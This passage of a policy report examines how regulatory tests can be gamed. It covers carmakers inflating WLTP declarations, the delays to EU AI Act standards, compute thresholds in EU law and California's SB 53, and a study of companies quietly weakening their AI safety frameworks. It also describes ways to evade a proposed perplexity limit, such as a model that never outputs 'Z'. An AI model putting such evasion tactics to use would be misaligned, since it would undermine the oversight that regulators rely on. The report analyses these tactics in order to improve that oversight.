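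A later and fuller Joint Research Centre analysis, *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles* (Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2020), covered 166 groups of similar vehicles approved during the first year of the WLTP. Declared CO2 values averaged 4 per cent above measured ones. The excess was below 5 per cent in about 70 per cent of the groups and above 10 per cent in about 4 per cent. The sample came from only eight manufacturers, three of which accounted for 85 per cent of it, so it may not represent the whole industry.

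Under the NEDC, manufacturers had typically declared values about 4 per cent below the measured ones. The new rules restricted low declarations, which explains why those stopped but not why companies went above the measurement. They might have done so for an innocent reason, such as leaving a margin in case later checks gave a worse result, but they had not typically left one under the NEDC. The change from low to high declarations fits the change in incentives well. The overall ratio between the two tests is weaker evidence, because researchers predicted before the switch that WLTP figures could be as much as 25 per cent higher.

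Transport & Environment argued that carmakers must have colluded, because many countries tax cars by their CO2 figures and a company that inflated them alone would put its customers at a disadvantage. This is only an inference, since each manufacturer's targets from 2021 depended on its own ratio and it could gain from inflating its results even without an agreement.

The European Commission changed the rules in December 2018, before the baseline year began. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) required fuel-saving technology to be running in both tests, and automatic cars to use the same driving mode in both. It also required a correction for the state of the battery. Manufacturers of car types already on sale had to show that their earlier tests had met these conditions or test the cars again.

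Manufacturers also had to report both the measured and declared WLTP values for every car registered in 2020. The EU used the measured values to calculate the fleet baseline for the 2025 and 2030 targets, which removed the benefit of declaring a high value. If a company missed the deadline, the Commission would generally use the measurement from the lowest-emitting version in each group of similar cars. This would lower the baseline, so companies could not gain by withholding data. Preventing unfair test settings was harder, because it relied on national authorities to check how each manufacturer had run its tests.

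### What fuel meters have shown since 2021

New cars registered in the EU since 2021 must carry a device that records their fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers and national authorities collect the readings, and the Commission compares them with the official figures. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed nearly 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023.

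| Year of registration | Gap for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

For cars without a plug, the WLTP is clearly better than the NEDC. The improvement also appears within a single source, the German website Spritmonitor.de, where the gap fell from a peak of about 37 per cent for cars registered in 2016 to 11 or 12 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023. Its users mostly drive private cars, which may explain why its figures are lower than those from the meters. The 2023 meter result is less certain because the sample covered only 13 per cent of these cars, and the gap would have been about 23 per cent without weighting to match sales.

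Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap because their official figure depends on an assumption about how much of their driving is electric. The test measures emissions with the battery charged and again with it empty, then combines the results using this assumed share, called the utility factor. A hypothetical car might emit nothing on battery power and 160 grams per kilometre on its engine. If regulators assume that it runs on electricity for 85 per cent of the distance, its official figure is 24 grams. If the actual share is only 25 per cent, it emits 120 grams, five times the official figure.

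The newest official data, in the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), came out on 3 September 2026. The agency says they cover 9.9 million vehicles registered from 2021 to 2024, including about 9 million cars. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* uses these data to calculate that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in official tests. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams, so plug-in hybrids emitted only about 14 per cent less on average.

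The targets rely on official figures, so these errors weaken them. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the official average for all new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Nearly all the real improvement came from people buying electric cars. Among cars with combustion engines, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by only 1 per cent.

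The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving in 2025, too late to affect the 2024 cars, and planned a second correction for 2027. Carmakers have lobbied to cancel it. A preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026).

National authorities also now retest cars already in use. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026), the Swedish Transport Authority found that one group of cars differed from its official figures by 6 grams per kilometre. The Commission applied the difference to every car in that group registered in 2024. Retesting enforces a car's laboratory figure, but it cannot correct a wrong assumption in the test itself, such as the utility factor.

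### What this means for other tests with legal consequences

A company whose penalties depend on a test has a reason to improve its result by any means the rules allow. Regulators therefore need data from ordinary use, preferably from a source the company does not control, and they need to decide in advance what will happen if those data and the test disagree. European regulators have had meter readings showing the plug-in hybrid gap since the 2021 models, but the formula is not updated automatically, so carmakers can still lobby against each correction.

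Converting results from one test to another needs its own safeguards, because the conversion can reward a bad result. The authority should identify who supplies each number in the conversion formula and whether they gain from a higher or lower one. It can then require measured values and identical test settings, and check both at random. The Commission caught the WLTP problem in time because it had test data two years before the baseline year.

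Developers of AI tests can convert scores with a linking study, in which they run the same systems on an old test and a new one. Car results are easier to convert because a given car burns about the same amount of fuel each time a laboratory repeats a test, and the physics is understood well enough for CO2MPAS to estimate a car's result on one test from its result on another. An AI model's abilities can change when someone gives it better tools or instructions, and a later model may improve much more on one test than on the other. A conversion based on this year's models could therefore be wrong for next year's.

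Field data are also harder to obtain for AI. A fuel meter records almost exactly what the CO2 law is meant to reduce, but no comparable instrument can measure a model's potential to cause rare, severe harm. The absence of incidents so far may only mean that nobody has yet tried to use the model to cause such harm.

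## The EU AI Act and the standards it depends on

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and relies on technical standards to explain how companies can meet them. European standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing those standards, and in 2026 the EU postponed the requirements themselves. When the EU replaced its car emission test, it could keep judging manufacturers by the old test until the new one was ready, but the AI Act had no earlier standards to fall back on.

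### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product safety laws have stated essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. These requirements can be very general. For example, the AI Act requires data to have "appropriate statistical properties" without saying which ones (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*).

A company may choose how to meet such a requirement. But if it follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the authorities must presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

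Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and an authority doubts that recruiters can oversee it properly. If the company can show that it followed a cited standard, the authority has to prove that the software still breaks the law. If no standard has been cited, the company has to justify the controls it chose.

Three private organisations write harmonised standards. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The process for harmonised standards has six main stages, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

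1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. The AI request has ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft. Commission officials attend their meetings and explain the law, but do not vote or write the text.
3. National bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft in a public enquiry.
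4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request. Its checklist asks, for example, whether other people could reproduce the tests and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts on the day of publication.

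The European Parliament or a member state can later object that a cited standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### Revising a cited standard

A citation names one dated edition of a standard. When a standards body publishes a new edition, companies that follow it gain no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited that edition too. The new edition goes through every step of the process again except the original request.

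A similar procedure took more than 13 years for gymnastic equipment, which comes under a consumer safety law. The Commission asked CEN for standards in September 2012. CEN responded by revising its existing standards, with new editions for vaulting horses in 2023 and asymmetric bars in 2024. The European Union published their citations in April 2026.

The old editions, from 2008 and 2003, keep their legal effect until 27 October 2027, according to Intertek's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards for Consumer Products Under the GPSR*. Manufacturers can therefore follow either edition for 18 months. This overlap gives them time to change their designs and, unlike the overlap between IPv4 and IPv6, has a fixed end. Gymnastic equipment changes slowly, so there may have been no hurry, but AI developers could not assume that a test written in 2012 would still be useful in 2026.

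### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, 14 months before the EU published the final Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. The Commission issued an updated request in June with a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

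The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers last updated in October 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and that the missing standards were one of the stated reasons. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, made the change on 29 May 2026 by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

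CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard for the Act on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The standard, EN 18286:2026, sets out how companies that provide AI systems should manage quality. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, so it now gives a presumption of conformity.

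A week after that citation, the other standards were still in development. EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the request. The legal duty it supports does not apply until December 2027, so companies have more than a year to adopt the standard before an authority can enforce that duty.

### Why the work was slow

The request covered systems as different as medical software and tools for schools, and much of it had no established practice to draw on. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also attributes the delay to the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus. He describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in European standardisation has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. The Commission has paid for outside experts where the standards bodies lacked technical knowledge.

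The committee could not simply adopt an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how organisations should manage AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because its definition of risk and overall aims differed too much from the Act's. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the Commission's researchers assessed eight other promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor.

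The Act also requires companies to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which are harder to write tests for than physical safety. For some medical tests, such as those for HIV, EU rules specify the number of experiments and the score needed to pass. As an example of an equivalent rule for recruitment software, Pouget and Zuhdi say the Commission could require an investigation whenever scores for men and women differ consistently by 20 per cent. They found that standards writers were reluctant to set such limits because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that these decisions belonged in the democratic process.

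The novelty of AI explains only part of the delay, because the standards system was already slow with better understood products. Smith points out that revising a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, and that makers of radio equipment waited until 2025 for harmonised cybersecurity standards.

### Speed and consensus

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the plan. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then return them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the standards bodies would skip the formal vote. They would save any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

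As the first drafts reached public comment, Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* described heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation and governance. Smith saw a conflict between meeting the legal deadline, then still August 2026, and producing sound standards with broad support.

The case for finishing standards quickly is that companies without one must find a more complex and expensive way to show that they comply. Pouget and Zuhdi warn that small firms could suffer most, as they did when the EU's data protection law left companies unsure what it required. Late standards also harm the public if legislators respond by postponing the law.

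The case for consensus is that these standards can affect people's rights, and a small drafting group may miss problems that others would notice. Holding comments over makes that risk more serious. If an expert points out during the enquiry that companies could easily cheat on one of the tests, but the enquiry is otherwise favourable, the faulty test could still go into the edition that gives companies legal protection. Correcting it would require another draft, enquiry, assessment and citation. The Commission could withhold that protection by refusing to cite the edition, but that would prolong the delay.

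The measures kept the public enquiry. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, said it had contributed to the first standard from the start and expected stronger safeguards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Skipping the vote seems easier to justify for a standard on record keeping, where a later correction may do little harm, than for one that affects who gets a job or a loan.

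The Act also allows the Commission to write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications would avoid the wait for consensus among hundreds of experts, but the Commission would have to supply the technical knowledge and settle the disputes itself.

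### The Ombudsman's findings on transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see how it worked. The European Commission (2025) had already confirmed to the group that the committee's minutes and list of participants were not public. Participants must agree not to reveal each other's identity or employer when they use information from the meetings.

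The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it had no official figures, and even the committee's internal list of members does not include their employers. A head count would also not show who wrote most of the text.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether this right extended to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argued that it did not, since a draft has no legal effect before citation.

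In a decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was reviewing the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

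Openness will matter again when JTC 21 revises its standards. Outsiders can compare two published editions and see that a requirement has become weaker, but without meeting minutes they can't easily find out who asked for the change or why. Browser makers handled a similar problem with SHA-1 by making payment companies apply for exceptions in public.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

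The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold, must also address severe risks such as loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

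By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice that it has endorsed.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Current subject | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
| Who writes the text | Experts in CEN and CENELEC | Experts convened by the AI Office |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity after citation | A recognised way to show compliance, with no presumption |
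| How the text changes | New edition, assessment and citation | Review and adaptation, which the AI Office organises |

A developer can use the Code to show the AI Office how it meets its duties under the Act, but if the Office disagrees, the developer lacks the legal advantage that a cited standard would give it. The Code cannot change those duties or bind a company that has not signed it. Such a company must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

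Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes of practice, particularly as standards emerge. A revision does not have to pass through CEN and CENELEC, so it could be much quicker than a new edition of a standard. This could also make the Code easier to weaken. Because signing is voluntary, companies may reject a stricter version, although the Act would still apply to them.

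The European Commission can also clarify the Code without rewriting it. One commitment requires developers to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking severe risks, and record this in their safety frameworks. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret that commitment and gives a detailed checklist. The Commission can issue such guidance quickly, but the guidance also shows that developers were working with a text that left important details unclear.

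### Fixed dates and fixed texts

The Act's original dates did not produce the standards in time. The United States set a date for ending analogue television after engineers had settled how digital television would work, but the EU set dates for following standards that nobody had written. Its deadlines also applied to companies that sell AI rather than to the private bodies writing the standards, which the Commission could urge to hurry but could not direct. The pressure did lead to the measures of October 2025, and the first standard followed nine months later.

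Postponing the law because its standards are late also means that a company that dislikes the rules can gain from slow drafting, and it may have experts on the committee. Because the minutes are closed, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed the drafting on purpose.

Citing one dated edition, however, can slow the adoption of new tests. If researchers discover a new way to attack AI systems, a standards body can add a test for it, but companies that follow the old edition keep their presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws the citation. A company that adopts the new edition early may have to justify its choice to the authorities, so early adopters take on an extra burden, as they did with IPv6.

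Defenders of dated citations can reply that legal certainty requires a fixed text, because a company that faces penalties needs to know which rules an authority will apply. If the law referred to the latest edition, a private committee could change companies' legal position or weaken a safety requirement without any public authority's approval. With a dated citation, the Commission has to examine each new edition before it gains legal effect.

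This is a good reason to keep dated citations, but it does not justify long gaps between them. The Commission could assess a new edition while the committee is still finishing it, as it partly did with the AI drafts in February 2025, and could set a short period in which both editions give a presumption of conformity. An authority can also challenge a product that follows an outdated edition, because the presumption can be rebutted.

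The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, says the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving fields, particularly software. As of October 2026, the Parliament and the Council still had to consider the proposal.

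## Compute thresholds in law and safety frameworks written by companies

Lawmakers in the EU and California decided which AI models need extra safeguards partly by setting a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California can change its threshold only by passing a new law. Safety frameworks, which describe how developers will test and control those models, are much easier to change because each company can rewrite its own. By late 2026, California's threshold did not cover some of the most capable models, and companies had weakened many of their commitments without clearly announcing the changes.

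### Why lawmakers counted training operations

A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, through a huge number of additions and multiplications. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

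Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so training compute is a rough guide to risk. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But compute does not measure danger directly, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. The article therefore recommends using a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, and providing a way to update the threshold.

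Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission can change that number through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

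California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General use regulations to change which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

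In place of the Attorney General's power, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature can ignore the recommendations. Leaving the decision to legislators keeps an official from extending the law to companies they never meant to include, but the EU gets similar protection by giving its legislators a veto, without needing a new law for each adjustment.

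The two laws also count computing differently. California's law counts computing used in the original training run and in later stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts a model to particular tasks. The EU's law also counts computing used to generate artificial training data, so the same model can have a higher total under EU law than under California's.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose, using invented figures, that building a model with some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations when a law comes into force, and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year.

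| Years after the law takes effect | Operations needed for the same ability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The higher threshold stops catching the dangerous model within a year and the lower one within three, even though neither law has changed. Research cited in the law journal article found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two and a half years.

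Rising spending on training is a reason to raise thresholds. Developers of leading models increased their training compute by four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold also covers models that are further behind the leaders each year. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover only the leading developers might need a higher threshold each year, while a law meant to catch a particular dangerous ability needs a lower one. California's Department of Technology has instructions to keep the definition at "the frontier", which could support an increase, but an increase could also exempt models behind the leaders whose abilities are still dangerous.

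On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the California threshold, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A commenter replying to that post noted that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed the threshold.

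Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models used about 100 times that much compute. Anthropic's disclosure four days later shows that some leading models used less than ten times the proposed number. His concern about cost still stands, since a lower threshold would cover more companies. California limits that burden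 by reserving its strictest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

### What SB 53 still covers

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations, so a Claude model below that threshold does not exempt Anthropic from the law. Some duties apply to the whole company, but most concern only its models above the threshold.

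| Duty | Who has it | Effect for a model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly and justify material changes | Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million | The company must still have a framework, but need not include this model in it |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | No report required |
| Tell the state about critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Reporting is optional |
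| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million | No summary required |

Anthropic has published a compliance framework that closely follows the wording of SB 53, so it evidently regards itself as covered. The main gap is that a developer could release a highly capable model below the threshold without the report the law requires for a larger one, and without disclosing a serious incident involving it. McCandlish said reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. A developer that kept all its models below the threshold would have no duties under these provisions, however capable the models were.

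### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. This measure takes better methods into account. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

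To calculate the loss, a developer takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity expresses the same result on a different scale. It is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

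Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not train a model past a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A company that found a more efficient training method would reach the limit with less compute, so the drift in the invented example would not occur, at least for improvements in pretraining.

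Pachocki acknowledged four problems:

- Results from different companies are hard to compare.
- A perplexity figure does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- The measure leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

OpenAI's models show how serious it is to leave out later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and its successor o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) read OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On this reading, a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. The reading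 is uncertain because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text and, during those years, changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the scores on the graph.

Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but objected to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily manipulate it. He also argued that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models.

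Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined these weaknesses in more detail in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They gave the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and the company could claim to be well within the limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but it may be unclear whether a change in tokens, training data or the training objective is a trick or a real improvement.

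They also expected unused discoveries to accumulate. If companies kept improving their methods while obeying the limit, someone could steal those methods, or a company that abandoned the agreement could catch up very quickly. Existing pretrained models might also already be good enough for companies to develop a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless supported the proposal. They thought a delay would be worthwhile even if companies later made up some of the lost progress. They also thought a first limit could become a standard for others to amend. They wanted an independent third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal did not provide, and preferred to restrict research on training methods as well.

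Critics identified these ways around a perplexity limit before anyone had adopted it, whereas European carmakers had already learned to pass the NEDC emissions test by the time regulators replaced it. Knowing the workarounds early helps only if the agreement names someone who can correct the measure. Without an auditor and an amendment procedure, companies could formally comply with the limit while continuing to improve their models through reinforcement learning.

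### How company frameworks change

A company can revise its safety framework far faster than California can revise its compute threshold. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether readers could tell from developers' announcements what had changed in their frameworks. Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven of those developers.

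1. He matched each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and noted any additions. A commitment could be as firm as "must" or as weak as "may".
2. He decided whether each change was material, meaning that it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who had to act, or what the company would disclose. Changing "will" to "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without altering its force was not.
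3. He recorded whether the company had strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document. If a change did some of both, he counted it as a weakening.
4. He checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Eight of the pairs came with an account of the revision, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The other four were all from xAI, which published no account.

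| What the company's account contained | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment or its general subject | 134 | 34% |
| No mention | 118 | 30% |

Under the strict standard, a change is silent unless the account identifies both the change and its direction, and 64 per cent of changes are silent. Under the lenient standard, a change is silent only if the account leaves it out entirely, and 30 per cent are.

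Microsoft, an example of the middle group, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, it described the change only as "adjusting the update cadence" to match regulatory obligations and did not say that reviews would become less frequent. SB 53 requires a yearly review, so the legal minimum may have given the company a reason to lower its voluntary standard.

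Across all twelve pairs, 75 per cent of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The figure is 70 per cent without the changes that went in both directions. Neither figure includes the 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, just under half of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The count also gives every commitment equal weight, so it cannot show whether a framework as a whole became weaker.

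Under the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were undisclosed, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

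### The part played by AI coders

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude model for the first round of coding. He reviewed 244 of the 710 results individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Claude then repeated the full coding three times without access to the earlier codes, and Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any repeat had differed. New copies of the model also recoded those commitments, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

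The coders largely agreed on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but they agreed less on whether a company had announced a change. On this question, the two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial.

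The strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 per cent in the re-examination, while the lenient one fell from 53 to 30 per cent, so the strict result is more dependable. No other person coded the documents independently, and Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test, also settled the disputes. All the AI coders came from one of the companies under study. A separate group of human coders would be a useful check, and Zhu has published the material they would need.

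The study does not compare its results with other industries, so it cannot show whether 64 per cent is unusually high. It also measures only what companies wrote. A company may have kept following a practice after removing it from its framework, or ignored a commitment it left in.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. Under the old version, Anthropic would compare each new model during training with an existing model that required a security standard called ASL-3. If the new model was at least as capable and the standard was not yet in place, Anthropic would pause training until it was.

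Version 3.0 replaced this with a conditional commitment. Anthropic would delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it had or would soon have a highly capable model, and had clear evidence that no competitor was about to match it. The commitment would lapse once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were difficult but "still achievable in the current environment" for a company acting alone, and that it would separately set out the risks the whole industry needed to address together. Its position resembles that of the certificate authorities that kept selling SHA-1 certificates because customers could buy them elsewhere. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals without making the world much safer. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety when competition is close, and version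 3.0 no longer promises a pause in those conditions.

Zhu counted this change as announced, but other changes in the same revision were harder to find. Version 2.2 had required a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better training methods) of an earlier one. Version 3.0 replaced this trigger with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the trigger. It also removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in the announcement.

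Anthropic's account of the revision was more than 14,000 words long, but it did not cover 58 of the 86 material changes by the strict standard, or 27 of them by the lenient one.

### Justifying a revision and listing its changes

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A justification gives the reasons for a revision, but without a list of changes, readers may not see which commitments the company altered. Even if a company explains its general approach at length, as Anthropic did, readers may have to compare two long documents to find out what it no longer promises.

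The changelog for Meta's 2026 revision includes a useful example of how to record a change. Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level. The changelog stated that the measure for that level had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The entry does not explain the decision, but readers can see what changed and ask Meta to defend it.

The EU's Code of Practice goes slightly further than SB 53 by requiring a changelog of how and why a framework changed, but Zhu argues that a general description would satisfy that too. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. The strict rate of silent changes was 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but the rate did not fall.

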